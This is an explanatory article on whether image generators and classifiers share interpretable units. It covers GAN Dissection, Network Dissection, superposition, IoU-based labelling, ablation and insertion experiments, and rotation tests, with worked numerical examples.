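# Shared units between generative and discriminative vision models

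## What it means for an image generator and a classifier to share a unit

A generative vision model is a neural network that produces images. A discriminative vision model takes an image and returns a label or some other compact description. Engineers train the two for opposite jobs, usually separately and often with different designs. Yet researchers keep finding individual components, called units or neurons, that respond to the same things in both, such as trees, faces, the outlines of objects and the colour red. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, found units for trees, doors and tables inside image generators. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, matched units between generators and five recognition models.

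Saying that an image generator and a classifier "share" a unit can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. The significance of such findings depends on which meaning is intended.

### Units and activation maps

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers, each of which turns its input into a new stack of grids. Each grid in the stack is called a channel, and Bau and colleagues call each channel a "unit". The grid of values a unit produces for one image is its activation map.

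In an invented example, a picture has a tree on the left, a house on the right and sky along the top. A unit in some middle layer has a three-by-three map with values 0, 0, 0 in the top row, 4, 1, 0 in the middle row and 5, 2, 0 in the bottom row. The high values are where the tree is. One picture proves little, since the unit might respond to green things or to anything on the left. But if the high values land on trees in thousands of pictures, whatever the trees' colour, shape and position, "tree unit" is a fair name for it. Real maps are usually finer, and a layer has many of them, one per unit. The middle layers that Bau and colleagues examined have 512 units each.

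Transformers, the newer design, cut the image into patches and compute a list of numbers for each one. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron in a transformer as one coordinate of the list inside an MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, the part of each block that processes each patch separately). The neuron's values across all patches also form an activation map, so one can compare units across the two designs.

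Studying single units makes more sense in some layers than in others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the coordinates of some layers are arbitrary. One can multiply the activations by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the next layer's weights, and the network will compute the same function with different coordinates. A nonlinearity such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero one coordinate at a time, removes the freedom to use any invertible matrix. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a *privileged basis*, and they reserve the word "neuron" for its coordinates. A privileged basis encourages meaningful properties to line up with single units but does not guarantee that they will. The numbering of the units is still arbitrary, because shuffling them and reordering the next layer's weights to match leaves the network's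 output unchanged. Unit 37 of one network therefore has no special relation to unit 37 of another, so researchers have to search for matching units.

### Two opposite jobs

A classifier models p(y|x), the probability of each label y given an image x. A photograph of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 numbers, and a classifier with a thousand categories reduces them to a thousand probabilities, nearly all close to zero. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of each example's correct label.

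A generator turns z, a list of random numbers, into an image. If training has gone well, the generator models p(x), meaning that the images it produces from many random z have the same distribution as the training images. A generator that also takes a label y as input models p(x|y), the distribution of images within one category.

Bayes' rule, p(y|x) = p(x|y)p(y)/p(x), relates classifying an image x to generating one from a label y. Given a perfect p(x|y) for every label and the frequency of each label, one could calculate the classifier's answers. The reverse is impossible because p(y|x) doesn't specify what images look like. So in principle the generator's task includes the classifier's. But a trained generator need not carry out the classifier's computation anywhere, and many generators can only draw samples, not compute p(x).

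The generators in the early experiments are generative adversarial networks, or GANs. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method, which trains two networks against each other. The generator G makes images from noise. The discriminator D receives an image, either a real one or one of G's, and returns the probability that it is real. Training revolves around one quantity:

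V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real images x and the second over random inputs z. Training alternates between updating D to increase V and updating G to decrease it. Goodfellow and colleagues compare G to counterfeiters and D to the police. Early in training, D detects G's images so easily that the second term provides almost no gradient for G, so in practice they train G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. They also prove that for networks of unlimited capacity the game has a single solution, at which G reproduces the data distribution and D outputs ½ for every image.

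The discriminator in a GAN is itself a classifier, with "real" and "generated" as its labels. The generator never receives a real image and learns about trees only from gradients passed through the discriminator, so a tree unit in the generator can't be a piece of a photograph copied directly into the weights. A recognition network therefore shapes every GAN generator from the start, though its task is very narrow.

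Most current image generators work differently from GANs. Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, calls diffusion models the driving force behind today's best systems. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mixed real images with random amounts of noise and trained a network to predict the noise, penalising its squared error. To make a new image, they started from pure noise and applied the network 1,000 times, removing a little of the predicted noise at each step. A diffusion network therefore takes noisy pictures as input, and its task at each step is partly recognition, so it differs less sharply from a classifier than a GAN's generator does. Some later versions turn noise into an image in a single step, and Dravid and colleagues use these for their comparisons.

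Researchers who match units count both classifiers and encoders as discriminative models. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that describes it, and may be trained without category labels. Some encoders learn to match captions to images. In self-distillation, a network learns to give the same output for two different crops of one picture, with a slowly updated copy of itself as the teacher. A masked autoencoder learns to fill in the pixels of hidden patches, so although it is counted as discriminative, it also does a modest kind of image generation.

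### Why a match is unexpected

A classifier starts with pixels and computes concepts from them. A GAN generator starts with noise and produces pixels only at the end, so anything like a concept has to form before the image exists.

The two networks also need different information. To label a photograph "church", a classifier can discard the weather, the number of windows and the colour of the bark on nearby trees. A generator has to determine all of these because they appear in its output. Bau and colleagues observe that a generator's middle layer must contain information about every visible object, since the later layers compute the image from it, so their open question is how the layer encodes that information. A classifier that sorts dogs by breed, by contrast, need not represent trees at all.

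Neither model's training formula has a term for individual units. A generator could draw trees well with the information about them spread across all 512 units of a layer, none of which responds specifically to trees.

Image generators and classifiers both learn from photographs of the same world. According to *Rosetta Neurons*, the prevailing theory in computer vision is that networks trained for different tasks share concepts because those concepts are present in the visual world. For example, if trees are a real regularity in images, a representation of trees is useful to any network that models images well. This makes it plausible that the two networks share information, but showing that each will set aside a single unit for it takes further argument.

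### Four claims behind the word "shared"

In one weak sense, a generator and a classifier share a unit if each has a unit with the same human label. To label a unit, a researcher picks a threshold, marks the positions where the unit's activation exceeds it, and compares the marked region with the region that a person or a segmentation program has outlined as, for example, "tree". If the overlap is large enough, the unit counts as a tree unit. But if the generator's tree unit responds to leafy crowns and the classifier's to trunks, both may overlap enough with the outlined trees to earn the label, even though they are never active in the same place. The method also misses any concept that isn't on the list of labels, and its results depend on how finely the list divides concepts.

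**Two units have correlated activations on the same images.** To test this without labels, the researcher feeds the generator's pictures to the recognition model and compares the two networks' maps position by position. Suppose a unit in the recognition model gives 0, 0, 0 in the top row for the picture of the tree and the house, then 0.6, 0.3, 0, then 0.9, 0, 0. These numbers are much smaller than those of the generator's unit, but the Pearson correlation between the two maps, which ignores differences of scale, is about 0.92. A real comparison computes one correlation over all positions of many images. The crown unit and the trunk unit would fail this test, with a correlation below zero. Two units that both respond to outlines or shading would pass, even if there were no word for the pattern they respond to.

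Correlation can match units that represent different things. A unit for sky and a unit for "upper part of the picture" will correlate over most collections of landscapes. Some pairs will also correlate by chance because there are so many candidates. Two networks of about 40,000 units each, the small end of the range that Dravid and colleagues cover among vision models, make 1.6 billion pairs. A count of matches therefore needs to be compared with a null control, which runs the same search where no real correspondence can exist.

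**The networks share a direction or a subspace, but no single unit.** Elhage and colleagues use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout, and treat each feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, or a weighted mixture of units. They admit that "feature" is hard to define, but prefer to define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular, and it also more or less assumes that large networks learn the same features. If a feature's direction runs along one unit's axis and no other feature involves that unit, the unit is *monosemantic*, meaning it responds to one coherent feature. A *polysemantic* unit responds to several unrelated features.

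The leading explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*, the storage of more features than a layer has units. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because one active feature also looks like weak activation of its neighbours. But rarely active features are seldom active at the same time, and the ReLU can filter out some of the noise. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

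In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) give an example that stores three colours in two units: red as (1, 0), green as (−½, √3/2) and blue as (−½, −√3/2). The first unit is polysemantic because it goes up with red and down with both green and blue. Every mixture has its own code if at most two colours occur at once, but if all three can occur together, different mixtures can share a code. For example, a dark red and a medium salmon both come out as (⅓, 0).

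A second network could store the same three colours in the same triangle, turned by 45 degrees. The two networks would hold identical information, and a rotation would map one exactly onto the other. But if the colours vary independently and by equal amounts, no unit in the first network would correlate with any unit in the second at more than about 0.71. With 512 uncorrelated units of equal variance and a random rotation, the typical correlation would fall to around 0.04, and a search for matching units would find almost none. Dravid and colleagues make the same point about their own method, saying that units that mix many features do so in ways specific to each network, so the matched units do not capture everything the networks share.

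A matched pair of units is a special case of a matched pair of directions, so claiming that two models share a direction is weaker than claiming that they share a unit. Matching directions are also easier to find by accident, because a weighted mixture of hundreds of units has hundreds of adjustable weights and can be fitted to almost anything on a small set of images. The match therefore has to hold on images that were not used to fit the weights.

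**Two units play the same causal role.** Correlation between units or directions doesn't show that the network uses them. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit which correlates highly with an object in the output might not cause that object to appear. They test for causation by ablating units (forcing them to zero) and inserting them (forcing them to a fixed high value). If ablating a set of units removes trees and inserting the same units adds trees, those units cause trees. Bau and colleagues also found that objects tend to depend on several units together, so an object that remains after one unit is ablated doesn't show that the unit plays no causal role.

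A further difficulty is that switching off a tree unit changes pixels in a generator, but in a classifier it changes the probability of a label such as "forest" or "park". We can say that the two units play the same role only if we describe the role loosely enough to fit both, for instance as "the place where the later layers get their information about trees". Two units could meet that description and still function very differently, because the generator's later layers have to produce the image of the tree, while the classifier's only have to use it as evidence for a label.

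## Tree, door and table units inside GAN generators

Bau and colleagues looked for object units in Progressive GANs, which Karras, Aila and colleagues introduced in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017). A Progressive GAN first learns to make very small images, then gains layers for finer detail during training. Each generator in Bau and colleagues' study learned from photographs of one scene type, such as kitchens, living rooms, conference rooms or the outsides of churches, from the large LSUN collection. Training used no information about the objects in the photographs, so if a church generator has a unit for trees, it was not explicitly trained to have one.

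*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up paper, describes the architecture in more detail. The generator takes 512 random numbers and passes them through 15 convolutional layers. Layer 1 has 512 units with maps of 4 by 4. The maps get larger and the units fewer towards the output, until layer 14 has 32 units with maps of 256 by 256, and layer 15 produces the colour image. Most of the experiments concern layer 4, which has 512 units with maps of 8 by 8. Each position in these maps corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels in the finished picture, which is big enough for a small door.

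Layer 4 must hold the information about trees in some form, so Bau and colleagues ask whether they can divide its units into those the trees depend on and those that have little effect on the trees. They first label the units using dissection, a procedure they had already applied to classifiers, and then force units off and on.

### Scoring a unit against an object

To find out how well a unit matches trees, the researchers do the following:

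1. They generate an image and enlarge the unit's map to the size of that image.
2. They mark every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold. The marked pixels form the unit's mask.
3. They run a segmentation network, which assigns the pixels of an image to objects, parts and materials. Its tree pixels form a second mask.
4. They divide the number of pixels that lie in both masks by the number that lie in at least one.

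The result is the intersection over union, or IoU. It is 1 if the masks are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose a unit's mask has 300 pixels, the tree's mask has 400, and they share 200. Together they cover 300 + 400 − 200 = 500 pixels, so the IoU is 200/500 = 0.4.

A single picture isn't enough, so the actual score for a unit u and a concept c uses averages over many generated images:

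IoU(u, c) = E|mask of u ∩ region of c| / E|mask of u ∪ region of c|

Both averages are computed before the division. A unit's tree score therefore falls when the unit is active in a picture without trees, because its mask increases the denominator but not the numerator.

The score depends on the threshold in step 2. A low threshold gives a mask that covers the tree and much else, and a high one gives a mask that misses most of the tree. For each pair of unit and concept, Bau and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises the *information quality ratio*, I/H. I is the mutual information between the two masks, which measures how much one learns about whether a pixel is in one mask from knowing whether it is in the other. H is their joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. The ratio is 0 if the masks are statistically independent and 1 if each completely determines the other.

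If the image in the example has 10,000 pixels, the ratio is about 0.20. Lowering the threshold might enlarge the mask to 700 pixels and the overlap to 300. The ratio would then fall to about 0.18 and the IoU to 0.375, so the higher threshold is better. Bau and colleagues choose thresholds on a separate set of images, so they don't fit the thresholds to the images on which they report the IoU.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the segmentation network in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* and trained it on annotated images to recognise as many visual concepts as possible. The version in *GAN Dissection* has labels for 336 classes of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Bau and colleagues add four labels per object class, for the top, bottom, left and right halves of the object's bounding box. This makes about 1,700 labels, and each unit gets the one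 with the highest IoU.

### The units they found

In layer 3 of the dining room generator, unit 65 matches tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and how cluttered they are, and Bau and colleagues say the only obvious thing they share is being tables. If the unit's mask and the tables cover about the same area, an IoU of 0.34 means that roughly half of each lies inside the other. The fit is loose, but the unit's map is too coarse to follow the edge of a table closely.

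In that layer, 31 of the 512 units match tables or parts of tables, and unit 65 is only one of them. In layer 4 of the living room generator, 65 of the 512 units match sofas, and the best of them has an IoU of 0.29. The labels don't show how these units differ from one another. Some may respond to particular kinds of sofa, or to sofas in particular places, or they may largely duplicate each other.

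The units also differ with the scene. Kitchen generators have units for stoves and cabinets, and the conference room generator has separate units for a person's head and body. The units in the church generator match grass, trees, sky, doors, roads, windows and steps. Dissection can only find units for objects that the generator draws, and a generator may never draw some of the objects in its training photographs.

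Object units are common only in some layers. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short version of the paper, gives counts for four of the 14 internal layers of the living room generator. The last column below is calculated from these counts.

| Layer | Units | Match an object | Match a part | Match a material | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.4% |
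| 4 | 512 | 86 | 149 | 10 | 48% |
| 7 | 256 | 59 | 48 | 9 | 45% |
| 10 | 128 | 19 | 8 | 11 | 30% |

Layer 1 has two matches, both for the top half of the ceiling. In layers 4 to 7, many units match objects and parts, with the greatest variety of objects in layers 4 to 6. From layer 10 on, most of the interpretable units match materials, edges and colours. Objects such as sofas therefore form in the middle of the network, between the random input and the pixels.

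The 149 "part" units in layer 4 may not all detect object parts. Most of the part labels are halves of bounding boxes, so a unit labeled "chair, bottom half" may respond to the legs of a chair or to whatever appears in the lower half of the chair's bounding box.

Changes in training affected the counts too. Bau and colleagues compared layer 4 in three versions of the Progressive GAN. The basic version had 167 matched units. The second version, whose discriminator also received a statistic about how much the images in a batch vary, had 189. The third version added a normalisation step at every position in every layer and had 226. The images improved in the same order, as the sliced Wasserstein distance, a measure of unrealistic image statistics, fell from 7.60 to 6.48 and then to 4.01.

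The number of units that match whole objects does not rise steadily as the generators improve. It fell from 74 to 55 and then rose to 82, and the second version's gain in matching units came entirely from parts, which rose from 84 to 128. Three models are also very few for a trend, and Bau and colleagues say that they did not design the method to compare the quality of GANs. I am more persuaded by their observation that the number of units that match objects and their average IoU both rise as a single bedroom generator trains. This would not happen if the architecture produced such matches regardless of what it had learned.

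### How far to trust the labels

A unit counts as matched if its IoU exceeds 0.05 and its pixel accuracy exceeds 0.75. The IoU condition is much weaker than the example of the table unit suggests. If a mask and an object have 400 pixels each, they need to share only 39 pixels to meet it.

How strong an IoU of 0.05 is as evidence depends on the size of the object. If a unit's mask and a concept each cover 10% of the pixels, independently and at random, they will on average overlap on 1% of the pixels and together cover 19%, which gives an IoU of 0.053. If each covers 1%, the expected IoU is only 0.005. A score of 0.05 is therefore good evidence for a small, rare object and poor evidence for a ceiling or a wall. The best dome unit in the church generator has an IoU of only 0.07, but that may be far above chance. The two ceiling units in layer 1 scored 0.10 and 0.07, and Bau and colleagues describe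 them only as biased towards the ceiling. Ceilings are always at the top of a room, so a unit can pass the test by being active mainly near the top of the picture.

Pixel accuracy, if it means, as usual, the share of pixels on which the two masks agree, helps very little. The unrelated masks that each cover 10% of the image agree on 82% of the pixels, because most pixels are in neither mask, so they also pass this condition.

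Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 such scores. They took units with a known best concept and either deleted half of the concept's labels at random or added about as many false labels as there were true ones. A reliable score should fall in both cases. IoU fell for about 94% of the units in the first test and nearly all in the second. Plain accuracy fell for only 24% and 70%, because it depends mostly on inputs that neither contain the concept nor activate the unit. So IoU is a sound measure, and the problem is the low cut-off. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that Pearson correlation identified the right concept more reliably than IoU did, probably because a threshold discards the differences between strong and weak activations.

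*GAN Dissection* does not measure how many units would match a concept by chance, for example in a generator with random weights or with the masks assigned to the wrong pictures. But Bau and colleagues compared their labels with people's. For each of the 512 units in layer 4 of a living room generator, between five and nine people saw the images that activated the unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and described them in a word or two. For 201 units, at least half of the answers were the same word. Dissection gave 154 of these units a label with an IoU above 0.05, and 104 of those labels matched the word people had used. Most of the others were near misses, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". In a second round, most raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels as accurate.

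So when people see a clear concept, the automatic label is usually right, but a labelled unit may not show a concept that people recognise. The table above lists 245 matched units in layer 4 of a living room generator. If that is the same network, about 90 of them have a label although people couldn't agree on a word for them. Synonyms may explain part of the gap, and some units may look clear only over a larger sample. But I would treat the counts as upper estimates of how many units a person would recognise as object units.

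People called unit 118 a sofa unit because its 20 strongest images mostly highlighted sofas, but dissection labelled it a ceiling unit because it was active mainly on ceilings across 1,000 images. Each label correctly describes part of what the unit does, so the unit looks polysemantic. A method that gives each unit only its best label can't show this, and other units with a single label may also respond to more than one concept.

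The fixed vocabulary also causes dissection to miss units that people can interpret. For 47 units, people agreed but dissection had no confident label. One of these units responds consistently to the white letterbox bars at the top and bottom of some pictures. The segmentation network has no label for such bars, so the unit counts as uninterpretable even though people can see what it does.

Segmentation networks also make mistakes. According to the 2020 follow-up by Bau and colleagues, this network's mean IoU was 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. It can do worse on generated images because they may look unlike any of its training images. When Bau and colleagues dissected an older and less realistic bedroom generator, the labels included "sky", "ground" and "building". These labels disappeared when the researchers excluded the units most active on unrealistic images.

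The segmentation network used in dissection is itself a discriminative model. Dissection labels a generator unit a tree unit when the unit's map overlaps with that network's "tree" output, so in a sense it already compares the two kinds of model. But the segmentation network was trained on categories that people supplied, so the match doesn't show whether a discriminative model would form a similar unit without being trained on tree labels.

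### Forcing units off and on

A unit that is active where trees appear in the image might only help to draw the shadows under them. To test what units contribute, Bau and colleagues ablate or insert them in the middle of the network, then run the remaining layers to produce the image.

Ablation can zero the units' maps everywhere or only at chosen positions. Insertion uses fixed values, denoted k in the paper, which are the same for every picture. For doors, each unit's value in k is its average activation at positions where the finished picture has a door, with more weight on positions that the door covers more fully.

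The *average causal effect* of a set of units U on a concept c compares the two interventions:

δ(U → c) = E[s(inserted image)] − E[s(ablated image)]

Here s is 1 where the segmentation network detects c and 0 elsewhere, and the average is over random images and positions. Bau and colleagues divide s by its average in unaltered images to make rare and common objects comparable. If trees cover 10% of the positions in unaltered images, 30% after the units are inserted and 4% after they are ablated, the effect is (0.30 − 0.04)/0.10 = 2.6.

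Insertion contributes 2.0 of that figure and ablation contributes 0.6. Ablation can never contribute more than 1, since it can't remove more trees than there are. So a large average causal effect may only show that the units are able to produce trees. The ablation results are a better guide to whether the generator normally relies on those units for its trees.

Finding the best set is difficult, because there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512 and nobody can try them all. Bau and colleagues instead give each unit u a number α between 0 and 1, which states how strongly to intervene on it:

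- partial ablation replaces the unit's activation r with (1 − α)r
- partial insertion replaces it with αk + (1 − α)r

At α = 0 the unit keeps its ordinary activation, and at α = 1 the intervention is complete. Because α can vary smoothly, gradient descent can adjust all 512 values together to increase the causal effect, with a penalty on large values to keep the set of units small. The search starts with each α proportional to the unit's IoU for the concept, and ends by keeping the 20 largest values and setting the others to zero.

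Doors are rare in church pictures, so most positions are useless for learning about them. Bau and colleagues therefore run the search on equal numbers of positions that have a door and positions that have none but would get one if all 512 units were set to k. For the final measurements, they use whole images for ablation and uniformly sampled positions for insertion.

The segmentation network helps to label the units, choose the set and measure the effect, so a set of units could score well just by making the network mislabel the images. This worries me less than the weak cut-off for labels, because we can look at the pictures to check whether the trees have gone.

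### Objects that vanish and objects that shrink

In the conference room generator, Bau and colleagues ablated five sets of 20 units, each chosen for one kind of object, and measured the effect over 1,000 random images. Ablating the sets for people, curtains and windows removed most of those objects. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

How easily an object can be removed depends on the scene as well as the object. Windows are easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they are as hard to remove as tables and chairs are in conference rooms. In some scenes the windows shrink or become fewer, and in others something similar, such as a painting, replaces them.

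Bau and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects whether an object is optional in the training photographs. Conference rooms often have no people in them but almost always have chairs. This seems plausible, but they don't test it. A simpler possibility is that more units represent objects that appear in nearly every picture, so enough remain to draw them after 20 are removed. Both explanations could be true, and ablating larger sets of units would help to separate them. If chairs disappeared after ablating 60 units, that would show the generator can draw a conference room without them.

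Many units contribute to drawing trees in the church generator. In the 2020 follow-up, Bau and colleagues ranked the units in layer 4 by their IoU for trees and ablated the top 20. Over 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3% while the buildings stayed the same, so the generator drew nearly half of the tree area without these units. The same paper describes a window unit in a kitchen generator. The unit's peak activation predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether an image has a large window, but the generator often draws large windows when the unit is inactive.

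Where a tree disappears, walls and windows appear in its place. Bau and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the generator represents more of the scene than appears in the image. The result is consistent with that, but the later layers might instead fill the gap with whatever usually surrounds a church wall, as they would for any other missing patch. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

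An experiment on a different problem suggests that the removal of people and windows depends on which 20 units are ablated. Some units in *GAN Dissection* are most active in pictures with ugly distortions, and a person can pick out 20 of them in about ten minutes. Bau and colleagues generated 10,000 images on which these units were highly active and measured their Fréchet Inception Distance, which estimates how far a set of images is from real photographs. Ablating the 20 units lowered the distance from 43.16 to 27.14, and people preferred the altered image 72.4% of the time. Ablating 20 random units had almost no effect, with a distance of 43.17 and a preference of 49.9%.

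A generator also has parts, such as these distortion units, with no obvious equivalent in a network that recognises things. These units cause clear, measurable defects in the image.

### Doors in walls but not in the sky

To insert doors, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in layer 4 of the church generator to their fixed values at a single position of the 8 by 8 map. A door often appeared when that position was on a building. Although the 20 values were the same each time, each door had a size, angle, material and colour that suited its building.

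Adding a door worked best where there was already a window, and it also worked on brick walls. An existing door could become larger. The same intervention produced no door in the sky or on a tree. The 2020 follow-up repeated the test at every position in 10,000 images and found that adding a door in either place was nearly impossible.

Forcing the door units on doesn't paste the same door into every part of an image, such as the sky, so the units don't hold a picture of a door. They seem to represent something more abstract, which later layers combine with the surroundings to produce a particular door or none at all.

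To find where the door disappears, Bau and colleagues traced the change through the later layers, dividing the change in each unit by that unit's typical activity. The small change in layer 4 grows until it peaks at layer 12. It has a larger effect on the last layers when the position is on or near a building, and a smaller one near trees and sky. This shows that the later layers suppress the door, but they say they don't know how, or why a door can't go in the sky. The simplest guess is that the generator was never required to produce a floating door in training, so its later layers never learned to turn that combination of activations into an image.

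Activity in a generator's door unit doesn't guarantee a door in the image. The same activity may lead to a wooden door, a stone doorway or an empty patch of sky, depending on the units around it. In a recognition network, a door unit's activity can be a correct or incorrect detection of a door in the image, so any comparison between the two units has to allow for this difference.

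## One dissection method applied to a scene classifier and a generator

Researchers found object-detecting units in classifiers several years before anyone dissected a GAN. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a convolutional network on 2.4 million photographs to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores. The training labels named the scene but not the objects in it.

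To find out what the network relied on, they took photographs that it classified correctly and erased one object at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least to the correct answer, until the network misclassified the scene. Beds remained in 87% of the bedrooms and bookcases in 96% of the bookstores. They then looked for single units that responded to such objects. Online workers viewed the 60 images that activated each unit most, with the active regions highlighted, then named a common theme and marked the images that didn't fit. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images.

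The last convolutional stage had 256 units. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type of lamp. But 115 units did not detect objects.

The number of units for an object type correlated more strongly with how often the object was the best single clue to the kind of scene (0.84) than with how often it appeared in annotated scenes (0.54). So the network seems to have formed units mainly for objects that helped with its task. If so, a generator might divide its units differently, because it has to draw common objects whether or not they identify the scene.

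### Replacing the workers with a score

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the labelling. The team assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, covering objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. People had outlined most of these pixel by pixel, so this version needed no segmentation network. A unit's mask is the set of positions where its activation is in its top 0.5%, and the unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

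This cut-off is lower than the 0.05 in *GAN Dissection* but harder to pass by accident, because the masks are so small. A random mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels has an expected IoU of at most 0.005, however large the concept. But concepts that cover more than about an eighth of the pixels can hardly pass, since even a mask entirely inside them is too small to reach the cut-off.

Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of *unique detectors*, the number of different concepts that at least one unit matches. Fifteen units that all match the concept "building" would add only one to this count.

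The method found many such detectors in networks trained on labelled scenes or objects, with more in those trained on scenes, but the kinds of units that form depend heavily on the training task. Networks trained on other tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame, had many texture units but few object units. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour units, presumably because its input had no colour.

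### Rotating the units

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random mixtures of units were as interpretable as the units themselves. If so, a label for a single unit might mean very little, because a tree unit would be only one of countless directions in the layer that respond to trees.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer. In an invented example with two units, a responds to lamps and b to sofas. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new units:

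r₁ = (a + b)/√2 and r₂ = (b − a)/√2

The first unit, r₁, rises for both lamps and sofas, and the second, r₂, rises for sofas and falls for lamps, so neither is a lamp unit. The next layer can still undo the rotation by computing a = (r₁ − r₂)/√2 and b = (r₁ + r₂)/√2, so the network's output can stay the same.

The experiment used the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early classifier, trained on 205 kinds of scene. The layer has 256 units, and a random rotation makes each new unit a mixture of all 256 old ones. This reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. Partial rotations reduced it by less, with larger rotations causing larger drops.

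In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and found a drop in both. To check that a network can learn to use a rotated layer, they also froze the lower layers of a scene classifier and retrained the upper ones from scratch, with and without a random rotation in between. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

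The rotated layer matched far fewer concepts than the original, although it contained the same information and was tested with the same labels, images and cut-off. Having 1,197 labels to choose from therefore does not by itself explain why dissection finds object units. The single units of a trained classifier are special directions, so it makes sense to ask whether another network has the same ones.

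The test also shows that a network can classify well without interpretable units. Two classifiers could have the same accuracy and hold the same information even if only one has a lamp unit. Task performance alone therefore can't explain why such units form. Something in training must favour these directions, such as the nonlinearity, which according to Elhage and colleagues makes features more likely to line up with units.

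Some training methods weaken the alignment. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, markedly reduced the number of detectors but left accuracy about the same. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its layers more easily as it learns.

Another kind of rotation test compares networks with each other instead of with human labels. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that Khosla and colleagues ran such a test on vision networks and found that the original units line up better across systems than randomly rotated versions do. This test is closer to what a claim about shared units requires, because it doesn't depend on a list of concepts.

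### What single units contribute to a classifier

A unit might be interpretable but matter little to the classifier's answers. Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that ablating class-selective units reduced overall accuracy no more than ablating other units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) confirmed that ablating a single unit hardly changes overall accuracy, but found large losses on a few classes, which barely affect the average over all 365. Ablating a bed unit in AlexNet lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%.

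They also ablated random directions by rotating the layer, setting one rotated coordinate to zero and rotating back. This did less damage to any one class than ablating a real unit. So the original units differ from random directions in how they affect the classifier's answers, as well as in how well they match human labels.

The 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues extended these ablations to groups of units. Their classifier is VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It was trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and its accuracy is 53.3%, compared with 0.27% for random guessing. The experiments concern its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, which has 512 units.

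One of these, unit 150, responds to airplanes. Airplane was not a training label, although five of the scene types involve aviation, such as runways and hangars. In scene photographs, the unit's IoU with airplanes is 0.09. In ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs labelled by object, its peak activation distinguishes airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy weights airplanes and other objects equally, so guessing would score 50%.

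For each kind of scene, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units by how much accuracy fell when they ablated each one alone. They ranked the units on training images and measured the results on new ones. For ski resorts, the four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows balanced accuracy for distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes and, where the paper reports it, accuracy over all 365 classes.

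| Units ablated in conv5_3 | Ski resort accuracy (chance 50%) | All-class accuracy (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units are thus nearly enough for the network to recognise ski resorts, and it can hardly do so without them. The pattern is similar on average across all 365 classes. Ablating a class's 20 most important units reduced balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while ablating the other 492 instead reduced it by only 3.6%.

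Classes other than ski resort must also use the 20 units, as one would expect of units for snow and trees. If the network lost all its accuracy on one average class and nothing else changed, its all-class accuracy would fall by about 0.15 points. The fall of 0.7 points is nearly five times that.

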